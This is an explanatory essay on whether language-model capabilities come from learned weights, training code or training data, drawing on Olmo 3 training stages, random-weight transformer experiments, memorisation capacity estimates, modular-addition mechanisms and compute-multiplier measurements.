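# Learned weights and training algorithms: where the capabilities of neural networks come from

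## What is in the weights, and what is in the code?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Programmers write the general form of the function as code, and an automatic procedure called training sets the weights. Training runs the function on examples and shifts each weight slightly towards values that give better results. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take a stretch of text and return a probability for every possible next piece of text. A trained network consists of a file of weights and a fairly short program that computes with them.

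The finished model may translate, write software or prove theorems, though no line of its code describes how to do so. Knowing which ingredient of training produces these abilities has practical as well as theoretical value. It helps developers who want a stronger model choose between better code, better text and more computation. To build a model without some dangerous skill, they also have to know when in training the model acquires it.

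### Training a model and running it

Two lines of notation keep the ingredients apart:

weights = A(architecture, data, seed, compute)

output = f(input; weights)

The function A is the training algorithm. It consists of an objective (what counts as a better result), an optimiser (the rule for changing the weights) and a schedule (how large the changes are at each moment, and when they stop). The architecture is the fixed pattern of operations that turns an input and the weights into an output. It determines the number of weights and how they combine, but not their values. Nearly all current language models use a version of the transformer, a 2017 design in which each position in a text can draw on information from earlier positions. The seed is the starting value for the random-number generator that sets the initial weights and shuffles the data. Compute is the amount of arithmetic, which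 grows with the number of weights and the amount of text. The recipe is the architecture and training algorithm together, without the data.

In the second line, f is the architecture as implemented in the program that runs the model. The semicolon separates the input, which changes with every use, from the weights, which stay fixed after training. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot does not change its weights.

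The usual objective is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the training program asks of each token in a text what probability the network gave it, on the basis of the tokens before it. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the text runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss at that point is −ln 0.25, about 1.39. At a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.11. Averaged over a batch of text, these penalties give a single number L, which training tries to lower by gradient descent. For each weight w, calculus gives the slope ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone grew slightly. The optimiser then moves the weight the other way:

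w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Practical optimisers refine this rule, but the principle is the same.

Andrej Karpathy's 2026 post *microgpt* implements this whole process in 200 lines of Python. According to The Daily Compress' summary of the post, also titled *microgpt* (2026), the model has 4,192 weights and is trained on 32,000 personal names spelled in an alphabet of 27 symbols. Before training, the loss is about 3.3, the same as for guessing uniformly among the 27 symbols (ln 27 ≈ 3.30). After 1,000 steps it is about 2.37, which corresponds to a choice among about eleven equally likely symbols. The script contains no rule about which letters follow which in a name. These regularities come from the list of names, and gradient descent stores them in the weights.

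Among models of useful size, fully open ones are the best to examine. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that published the training code, the data, and the intermediate and final checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The smaller model has 7 billion weights and the larger 32 billion. In pretraining, each update of the 7-billion model averaged over about 4 million tokens, so training on 5.9 trillion tokens took nearly one and a half million updates. The learning rate never exceeded 0.0003.

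### How large each part is

Ettinger and colleagues trained in a 16-bit number format, so each weight takes two bytes and the 7-billion-weight model fills 14 gigabytes. Karpathy's earlier *nanoGPT* trains a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about 300 lines of code for the training loop and 300 for the architecture. That code takes up tens of kilobytes, several hundred thousand times less than the 14 gigabytes of weights. Karpathy's fuller package, *nanochat*, covers every stage up to a chat window in about 8,000 lines, according to Hackaday's *nanochat lets you build your own hackable llm* (2025), and yields a model of 1.9 billion weights.

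The large software libraries that short scripts rely on make the arithmetic fast and convenient, but they contain no knowledge of France or of spelling. The 200-line script uses no such libraries, and Karpathy described everything it leaves out as "just efficiency."

The difference in size is weaker evidence than it looks, however. An untrained network with the same architecture also fills 14 gigabytes, with random numbers that a few lines of code and a seed could regenerate. In principle, anyone with the code, the data, the seed and enough computers could also regenerate the trained weights, apart from small differences in how hardware rounds and orders its sums. We can therefore learn from file size where the result of training is stored, but much less about where it came from. Comparing the weights with the training data is more informative. At 4.5 bytes per token, the figure for Olmo's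 web text, 5.9 trillion tokens take up about 27 terabytes, nearly two thousand times the size of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights. The weights therefore cannot be a copy of the text, and whatever they retain of it is heavily condensed.

### Changing one part at a time

An experiment can change one argument in this notation and keep the rest fixed. Ettinger and colleagues did this with the data used late in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. They ran the same code for 100 billion tokens on two different mixtures, one rich in general questions and answers, with no mathematics or code, and the other rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The model trained on the general mixture scored 27.5 on their collection of mathematics tests and 11.9 on code, while the model trained on the technical mixture scored 60.8 and 35.6. On non-scientific multiple-choice questions, the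 general mixture gave the higher score, 78.1 against 69.6.

The seed matters less, but it still matters. Two runs of this late stage on the 32-billion-parameter model, with different seeds, scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues then merged the two sets of weights, without any gradient descent, into one model that scored 69.7.

One can also keep the weights and change the program that runs them. The code in *nanoGPT* can run the weights that OpenAI released for GPT-2 because it performs the same operations as the original program. HarleyCooper (2025), in *nanochat*, a page for a home-trained chatbot, warned users that the model produced gibberish because the files for the tokenizer (the component that converts text to tokens and back) no longer matched the weights. The weights were intact, but the program was attaching them to the wrong pieces of text. A program can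 also place a carefully designed prompt in front of the user's text, which can make a model follow instructions it otherwise tends to ignore, without changing any weights. Strictly, a model's abilities belong to the weights together with a program that uses them correctly, though it is convenient and mostly harmless to say they are "in the weights".

### The stages of a current model

So far A has stood for one procedure. In a current language model it is a sequence of them, each starting from the weights that the last one left behind. These are the stages for the 7-billion version of Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out its reasoning before it answers:

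| Stage | Material | Amount | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages (76%), academic documents (14%), program code (7%), mathematics pages and reference works | 5.9 trillion tokens | Correct prediction of the next token |
| Mid-training | Selected web text, mathematics, code, questions and answers, instructions, worked reasoning | 100 billion tokens | The same |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with mid-training text | 50 billion tokens | The same |
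| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with full answers | 2.27 million examples | Reproduction of the given answer |
| Preference tuning | Prompts with a better and a worse answer | 200,000 prompts | The better answer over the worse |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a way of grading answers | About 105,000 prompts | Answers that earn a high grade |

The 32-billion-parameter model went through the same sequence, but its pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens and its long-context stage used 100 billion. The model produced by pretraining is called the base model. Ettinger and colleagues extend that term to the model produced by all three prediction stages, which together used over 90% of the project's computation.

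Mid-training uses the same objective as pretraining, but on better or more specialised text. It is short, yet it can greatly improve a model's performance on some subjects. Mid-training on less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining raised the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 62.3 to 66.9.

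Everything after the prediction stages is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict tokens, but the text is now a prompt followed by the kind of answer the developers want. For Olmo 3 Think, most of these answers came from other companies' reasoning models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, so the project's data was partly produced by other models' weights. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers. For each prompt, the team took a preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a rejected one from a far weaker model of the same family, then adjusted the weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. When the team instead fine-tuned the model to imitate the stronger Qwen model's answers, it got worse. Answers that no longer helped as examples to imitate still helped when paired with worse ones, which shows how much can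 depend on the algorithm when the data is nearly the same.

In reinforcement learning, developers supply problems and the model produces its own attempts at them. A program compares a mathematical answer with the reference solution, or runs submitted code against tests, and returns a reward. Training then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable. When a program can check correctness automatically, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Olmo's mixture also included general conversation, where another language model judged the responses.

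### Capability, behaviour and scores

Explaining what each stage contributes requires separating a model's behaviour from its capability, which a single test score combines. Behaviour is what a model tends to do in ordinary use, and capability is what it can achieve on a task with a stated amount of prompting, sampling or further training. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to pick a lock may still be able to explain it. A base model given a question may continue with five more questions, as though completing an exam paper, yet answer correctly once the prompt includes a few solved examples.

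The words "under a stated budget" are essential. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that a language model gives practically every string of text a probability above zero. Without a limit, the answer to "could the model have produced this?" is therefore nearly always yes, which makes the question uninformative. They propose asking what a model can produce in practice, and they stress that the answer depends on the base model, the sampling method, the means of recognising a good answer and the computation available. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a one in a thousand chance of being correct. Someone who reads a single attempt will probably conclude that the model cannot do the problem, while someone with a thousand attempts and a reliable checker has about a 63% chance of finding at least one correct proof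 (researchers call this probability pass@k, here with k = 1,000). Further training needs a limit for the same reason, because with unlimited training even a network with random weights would count as capable of anything its architecture can express.

On this basis Li and Liu distinguish *elicitation*, which makes a model do reliably what it could already do within the budget, from *creation*, which brings new abilities within reach. One cannot tell which has happened from the name of the method alone, since supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may add abilities that were out of reach before, and reinforcement learning may only make an existing ability reliable.

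A benchmark score is distinct from both the weights and the code. It is a single measurement, made with one prompt format and one way of reading the answer. In a small trial, Ettinger and colleagues added chat data to the mid-training text, including the special markers that open and close a speaker's turn. The resulting model scored 0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without the markers, the score was 49.43, and with ordinary text in their place it was 46.02. The model could still do arithmetic, but it had begun to put the markers into its answers, and the scoring program could not parse those answers. Scores can also be too high. When the team removed leaked test questions from their mid-training data, results on several benchmarks fell, although some of the fall may reflect the loss of legitimate practice material removed along with the leaked questions.

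### Why there is no automatic percentage

"Where does the capability come from?" sounds like a request for shares: so much from the code, so much from the data. It is really a question about counterfactuals, that is, about what the model could have done had one ingredient been different. The trouble is that the ingredients interact. Consider a laboratory that replaces both its training code and its data, and suppose it has tested all four combinations:

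| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | 20 | 40 |
| New code | 30 | 70 |

The overall gain is 50 points. If the laboratory changes the code first, the score rises from 20 to 30, so the code accounts for 10 points and the data for the other 40. If it changes the data first, the score rises from 20 to 40, and the new code then raises it to 70, so the code accounts for 30 points. The code's share of the improvement is therefore a fifth or three fifths, depending on the order, even though the measurements are the same. The shares differ because 20 of the 50 points appear only when both changes are present, since the changes add 10 and 20 points separately but 50 together.

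Averaging over the two orders gives the code 20 points and the data 30. Game theorists call this rule the Shapley value, and one of its advantages is that the shares always add up to the total. But the rule splits the joint gain equally, which is a choice that doesn't follow from the four scores. A different starting point, such as an even older code base, could also change the shares.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between stages of training. Suppose a pretrained model scores 20 on a test before fine-tuning and 70 after, while an untrained network given the same fine-tuning scores 0. Fine-tuning added 50 points, more than two thirds of the final score, but without pretraining all 70 points would be lost. People who argue about whether fine-tuning "really" produced the ability are often just choosing different baselines. There is a definite answer to the narrower question of how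 much a particular change alters what the model can do within a given budget when everything else is held fixed.

### The claim in two halves

Many researchers and developers hold that pretraining supplies most of a language model's capability and that later fine-tuning mainly shapes its behaviour. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known version of this view in *LIMA* and called it the superficial alignment hypothesis. They wrote that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The "subdistribution of formats" is the helpful, orderly style of an assistant's reply, one of the many kinds of text, from forum arguments to legal notices, that a pretrained model can produce. Their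 main evidence was that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples turned a 65-billion-parameter base model into a respectable assistant.

Either half of the superficial alignment hypothesis could be true without the other. Pretraining might supply most of the capability but also instil habits that fine-tuning never fully removes. Or fine-tuning might set the manner of the answers and, with enough of the right material, also add skills. The hypothesis is also worded too imprecisely to test as it stands. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, complain that it leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so supporters and critics have been able to argue while meaning different things by these terms.

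Zhou and colleagues also had a simpler process in mind, with pretraining followed by a single phase of tuning. Mid-training has features of both. It trains the model to predict tokens, as pretraining does, but the Olmo 3 team included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The 36-point rise in mathematics therefore supports the first half of the hypothesis if mid-training counts as pretraining, but is evidence against it if mid-training counts as tuning.

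## What does training put into the weights that an untrained network lacks?

The baseline for measuring what pretraining adds is the same architecture with its random starting weights. On most tests, this untrained network does no better than guessing. But those scores understate how useful random weights can be. Several groups of researchers have achieved good performance with randomly initialized networks by training, or just selecting, part of the network.

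### Random layers with trained ends

A transformer has an embedding table, which turns each token and each position into a vector (a list of numbers). Its inner layers transform these vectors, and an output layer converts the last one into a score for every possible next token. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) filled the inner layers with random numbers, froze them, and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. In their main experiments, about 25.2 million weights stayed frozen. They trained between 90,000 and 627,000 weights, depending on the task, or at most 2.4% of the network.

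They set it four tasks. In modular addition, the network receives two numbers and has to return what remains after dividing their sum by 199. The needle-in-a-haystack task lists up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then repeats one marker, and the network has to supply the matching value. Decimal addition uses two ten-digit numbers. In parenthesis balancing, the network has to judge whether the brackets in a string of up to 60 open and close properly. These are the median accuracies over ten random starts, where width means the length of the vectors:

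| Task | Random inside, width 1,024 | Random inside, width 16 | Fully trained transformer, width 1,024 | Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 53.0% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

The LSTM, an older design that reads a text one token at a time, reached only 53% on decimal addition with all of its weights trained, so part of the success comes from the transformer architecture. Width also matters, since at width 16 the random network failed at modular addition while a fully trained transformer scored 97.2%. Zhong and Andreas explain the difference by what they call subspace selection. A wide random network performs many computations on different combinations of its inputs, and the trained embeddings steer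 the tokens into the few directions in which the required computation occurs.

Training the embeddings improves performance more than training the output layer. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, the network scored 17.7% on the needle task and 27.3% on decimal addition. On modular addition, it fitted 47.9% of the training examples but got only 0.4% of new ones right, about the rate of guessing among 199 answers. Training only the embeddings gave perfect scores on three tasks, but just 1.2% on new modular addition examples. When they froze the position vectors and trained the rest of the embeddings and the output layer, accuracy on decimal addition fell to 48.5%.

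The method worked poorly on material without a compact rule. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random number to each of 262,144 pairs of integers and trained two networks of width 128 to memorise the list. The fully trained network recalled 80.5% of the answers, and the one with random layers recalled 4.5%. Having fewer trainable weights does not explain the gap, because the random network stored only 0.41 bits per trainable weight, against 2.88 for the fully trained one. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by OpenAI models, the random network reached a loss of 2.64, equivalent to choosing among about fourteen equally likely tokens. Full training reached 1.35, equivalent to fewer than four. A fully trained network with 0.7 million weights did as well as the random one with 10 million trainable weights, and adding random layers did not help. The random network's stories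 were mostly grammatical and kept to the right character, but they made little sense ("Max cried and came to him").

### Selection as a form of learning

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, tested whether an untrained network could already contain a solution to a task. They gave every connection in a network the same weight and searched for wiring that worked whatever that weight was. Their program started with sparsely connected networks, tested each at six values of the shared weight between −2 and 2, and made altered copies of the best. One of the resulting networks recognised about 92% of the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection. In a simulation where a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it, the best wiring averaged 515 points with a random shared weight, against 7 for a conventional network. Ordinary training of the individual weights raised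 both above 900. But when each connection had its own random weight, the specially wired network scored only 57, because its wiring depended on all the weights having the same sign.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, kept a standard architecture and searched for connections to remove. Their algorithm gives every weight a score and uses only the 30% with the highest scores in each layer. Gradient descent adjusts the scores but leaves the random weights unchanged. They extracted a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights from an image-recognition network with 69 million random weights. The subnetwork classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same as an ordinary trained network of similar size. Training all 69 million weights gives 78.1% accuracy.

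Choosing among random weights also works in other networks. In *Slot Machines* (2021), training picks each weight from a few fixed random values, and a small network with only two values per connection reached 97.0% on MNIST. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) found subnetworks of a random transformer that could translate. With pretrained embeddings, these came within 2% of a small trained transformer's score on one translation test and within 8% of a larger one's on another. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) studied attention, the operation by which one position in a text draws on others. They proved that a sufficiently wide random attention layer very probably contains a subnetwork that approximates any given attention layer with the same input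 size. The required width grows only slightly faster than the input size.

The generality of that theorem limits what we can conclude from it. If a random layer contains an approximation of every attention layer, it contains useless ones too, and something has to identify the right one. In the image experiment, the search for a subnetwork used labelled photographs. Keeping 30% of 69 million weights means picking one of roughly 2^61,000,000 possible subsets, so the choice can carry about 61 million bits of information, more than enough to hold what the network learned. Such a subnetwork is "untrained" only in the values of its weights. The random transformers are also only partly untrained, because their embeddings went through thousands of steps of gradient descent. In the notation for training, A still takes data and returns something learned, but it returns a list of connections or a table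 of vectors instead of a full set of weights.

Freezing one component at a time gives more direct evidence about the architecture. In an attention layer, each position computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at each earlier position. The better the match, the more information passes between the two. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze the weights that produce queries and keys at random values and trained all the others. On educational web text the loss was 3.16, close to the 3.05 of an ordinary transformer. When they fixed the attention pattern itself at random, so that it no longer depended on the text, the loss rose to 4.08. This suggests that the architecture has to let the text determine where information flows, and that the exact values of the weights that compute the match matter less,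 as long as the layers around them can adapt.

Random layers are still a poor replacement for trained ones. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six frozen layers from Google's pretrained Gemma 4 31B with six random layers of the same width. The random layers did worse at copying and addition. A third task was based on a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a fixed local rule. On this task, the random layers' training loss stayed at 0.693 for 50,000 steps, the same loss as guessing at random between two answers.

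### Facts, in bits per weight

The random transformer failed on arbitrary associations, which are also the easiest part of training's contribution to measure. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. One person's details, excluding the name, contain 47.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on these biographies and used the loss on the names and details alone to calculate the minimum amount of information the weights must hold.

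Allen-Zhu and Li found that trained models with between 1 million and 500 million weights stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. At that rate, storing one person's details takes about 24 weights. To reach 2 bits per weight, each fact had to appear about 1,000 times in training, in varied wording. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to 1 bit per weight. After some fine-tuning, the models could also use the facts to answer questions, so they could do more than recite them. Reducing the precision of each weight from 16 bits to 8 after training did not reduce capacity, but reducing it to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful passages reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate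 that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more than the facts in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on data that contained no facts or patterns. Each training string consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. A model that has never seen the string needs at least 704 bits on average to encode it. If a trained model's loss on the string is only 100 bits, its weights must supply the other 604. Morris and colleagues added up this difference over all the training strings and enlarged the training set until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training in 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits in each weight were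 not used to store the training data.

The estimates of 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter differ mostly because the two methods count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the name and listed details in a biography, while Morris and colleagues count every token in a random string. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applies both methods to the same 16-bit models trained on invented people, and the method of Morris and colleagues gives results 1.55 to 2.13 times as high, a range that includes the ratio of 3.6 to 2. The difference is information about individual people that Allen-Zhu and Li's method doesn't count.

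The number of bits memorized per weight also depends on training time. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string measurement on a model with 2.2 million weights and got 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per weight, using random labels instead of whole random strings. These numbers vary with the setup, but 2 to 4 bits per weight is a fair summary for transformers trained to saturation on text-like data.

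Tan and colleagues also tested whether pretraining helps a network store arbitrary data, and found that it does not. They froze a network, inserted a small set of new trainable weights into its layers (an adapter), and trained those to memorise random strings. The adapter first stored 2.80 bits per trainable weight in a pretrained network and only 0.71 in a random one, because the random network's output scores were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%. After they added one trainable number to scale the scores, the random network reached 3.23 bits and the pretrained one 2.96. The position of the trainable weights makes a large difference, since those spread through a random network stored several times as much as those Zhong and Andreas had placed only at its ends.

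A model that can store only a few bits per weight must also learn general patterns to predict a training set too large to memorise. If the figure from Morris and colleagues holds for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, which is far larger than the 20 million weights of their largest capacity test, that model can store about 3 gigabytes of arbitrary detail from its 27 terabytes of pretraining text. Unlike random strings, real text has patterns that recur in millions of documents, and a model can use them to predict much of the text. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on web text, the models largely memorised training sets smaller than their capacity. Once the training set exceeded that capacity, the models stored less about individual passages and predicted new text better.

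### A procedure nobody programmed

Modular addition is the best-understood case of a network that moves from memorised answers to a general method. In modular addition, the count starts again at a fixed number p, just as hours start again at twelve on a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. The network is trained on some pairs (a, b) with their answers and has to find the answers for pairs left out of training. Memorising the training pairs would not help with the others.

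As *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) recounts, Neel Nanda and colleagues and Andrey Gromov showed in 2023 that trained networks solve the problem with waves. The embeddings place the numbers around a circle, with a at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k, the frequency, determines how many times the numbers wind round the circle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and whole turns drop out by themselves, exactly as modular addition requires. For each candidate answer c the network computes a score:

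score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over several frequencies k

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p. Every angle is then a whole number of turns, and every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer the cosines differ and largely cancel. Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, which leaves 2 after division by 7, so c = 2 should win:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
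|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the correct answer, 2, would score 1, just ahead of its neighbours at 0.62. Three frequencies together clearly separate 2 from all six wrong answers.

The network still has to compute a function of a + b from a and b, which enter separately. It can use the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which requires products. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) describes a small network that gets these products by squaring. If a unit adds cos x and cos y and squares the sum, the result includes the term 2 cos x cos y. Squaring also produces unwanted terms, but these have different phases in different units and mostly cancel when the output layer sums the units, leaving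 the sum of cosines in the formula above.

When Zhong and Andreas trained transformers on modular addition with the inner layers left random, the embeddings also arranged the numbers in circles, although nothing in the training code specifies circles or cosines. Training therefore supplied the crucial part of the method even in these networks, which fits the failure of the version that trained only the output layer.

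Researchers are still studying how gradient descent arrives at this solution. Networks often memorise the training pairs first and answer new ones correctly only much later, a delay called grokking. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) suggests that part of the solution is already in the weights before this late improvement. Its experiments took networks trained with so many false answers that they scored 0.40% on the task, read the phases of the waves from their weights, and built cleaned-up networks with the same phases. These scored 95.8%. The researchers supplied the ideal wave shape, which accounts for part of the improvement, but the phases came from the failing network. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), several frequencies compete within each unit early in training, and their random starting strengths and phases determine which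 one dominates. Weight decay, a routine part of the optimiser that pulls weights towards zero, later removes what is left of the others. The random seed therefore influences which frequencies a network uses. It is harder to explain why training produces waves at all, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* points out that training does not have to find a wave solution just because one exists. Its explanation starts from the statistics of the training pairs and traces how the largest terms of the gradient favour particular waves.

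Such weights can also be written directly. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), language models wrote the weights of small transformers, nearly always without using the task's data. Of 78 runs on tasks with an exact algorithm, 76 produced networks with perfect accuracy on hidden test cases. But those language models had themselves learned from data, and this method works best when a person or model can state the procedure, which nobody can do for continuing an arbitrary web page.

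### A learning procedure inside the weights

Some of the procedures that training leaves in the weights are themselves ways of learning. A language model given a few examples of an invented task in its prompt can often handle the next case correctly, although none of its weights change, an ability called in-context learning. During training, the code is the algorithm and the weights hold the learned content, but here the weights serve as the algorithm and the examples serve as the data. What the model learns from the examples exists only as temporary values inside the network while it reads the prompt.

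The simplest form is looking something up in the prompt, as in the needle-in-a-haystack task, and researchers understand it fairly well. In the networks that Zhong and Andreas examined, first-layer attention tags each value with the marker that precedes it. Second-layer attention then matches the repeated marker at the end of the prompt to the value with the same tag and copies that value. This arrangement is called an induction head. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, retrieval depended heavily on induction heads. A network with random, frozen query and key weights still formed them and retrieved the right value 97% of the time from lists of up to 30 pairs. With a fixed attention pattern, which makes matching impossible, the network was right 11% of the time.

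More ambitious claims concern examples from which the model has to infer a rule. Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, then gives 4. The hidden rule is y = wx with w = 3, so the correct answer is 12. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from w = 0, would take a first step to w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. With a learning rate η of 0.1, this is 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, so the prediction for 4 is 6. A second step moves w to 2.25 and the prediction to 9. Further steps bring the prediction closer to 12.

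*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how attention can do the same arithmetic. In linear attention, a simplified form, the new input x* acts as the query, each earlier xᵢ as a key, and each yᵢ as the information to pass on. The layer then computes Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x*), which is the prediction after one step of gradient descent, up to the factor η. Additional layers can perform more steps.

Transformers can do this in principle, and the main evidence that trained ones actually do dates from 2023. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews it. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on many small regression problems and found that they could emulate gradient descent and ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained transformers closely matched gradient descent, including improved versions that correct for the curvature of the loss. Ahn and colleagues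 proved that the best possible weights for a single linear attention layer carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses different step sizes in different directions. Training sets those step sizes to suit the kind of problem most common in the network's training data, so even the algorithm in the weights depends on that data.

It is much less certain that large language models work like this. The proofs and the cleanest experiments concern simplified networks trained only on regression, with prompts of neat input-output pairs. *Learning without training* (2025) describes an unresolved disagreement over whether language models learn a new task from the prompt or whether the examples mainly direct them to one they learned in pretraining. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites evidence that language models do arithmetic with a collection of memorised heuristics, and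 that superficial changes to school mathematics problems lower their scores. Both findings are hard to reconcile with the faithful execution of a general algorithm, though neither is directly about regression in the prompt.

The sum Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x*) is both one step of gradient descent and a vote in which each example counts in proportion to its similarity to the new case, so agreement between a model's predictions and those of gradient descent does not always show which description is correct. Hsu and Lai (2026) took the second description to its extreme in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proving that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function from a broad class by similarity-weighted averaging, provided it receives a suitable prompt. That prompt is a sequence of vectors that must be calculated for those particular random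 weights by solving systems of equations, and plain examples would not work. A pretrained language model can use examples written in ordinary text without such preparation, and on either account of the mechanism, this ability comes from training.

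## Do better recipes or better data explain the gains in pretraining?

Matching an old language model has become far cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) cites Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, *nanochat* reached the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Cheaper chips explain part of the saving. Better recipes and better text explain the rest, but researchers disagree about the proportions.

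### Reading a multiplier off two curves

Researchers express such savings as a compute multiplier, the factor by which an improved method reduces the training compute needed to reach a given score. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the example of a 2× multiplier that lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the multiplier as a function f(C), such that a model trained by the old method with compute C performs as well as one trained by the new method with compute C/f(C).

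To measure the compute multiplier, researchers train models of several sizes with each method and plot the scores against compute, on an axis where each step is a tenfold increase. Compute is counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. The multiplier is the compute the old method needs to reach a chosen score, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same score. If the old method needs 8 × 10^18 FLOP and the new one 2 × 10^18, the multiplier is 4. It shows up on the graph as the horizontal distance between the two curves at that score.

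When the curves are parallel, that distance is the same at every score, and the improvement is scale-independent. When the new curve is steeper, the distance grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes a hypothetical method with a 2× gain at 10^15 FLOP and a 1,000× gain at 10^25 FLOP. A multiplier therefore means little unless we know the amount of compute at which it was measured.

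### Seven recipes, seven corpora

An experiment published in September 2026 varied recipe and data separately, using one openly published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and include changes to the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the way the network represents word order. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

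The experimenters trained models from scratch with the same tokenizer at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, and chose the best model size for each combination and budget. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever corpus resembled that text.

At 10^19 FLOP, the better data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and the better recipes gave 3.7. The experimenters also tested all 49 combinations of the seven recipes and seven corpora at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They fitted the scores with a formula in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed number of points. The formula explained 88% of the variance, so they concluded that the gains from recipes and data are mostly independent.

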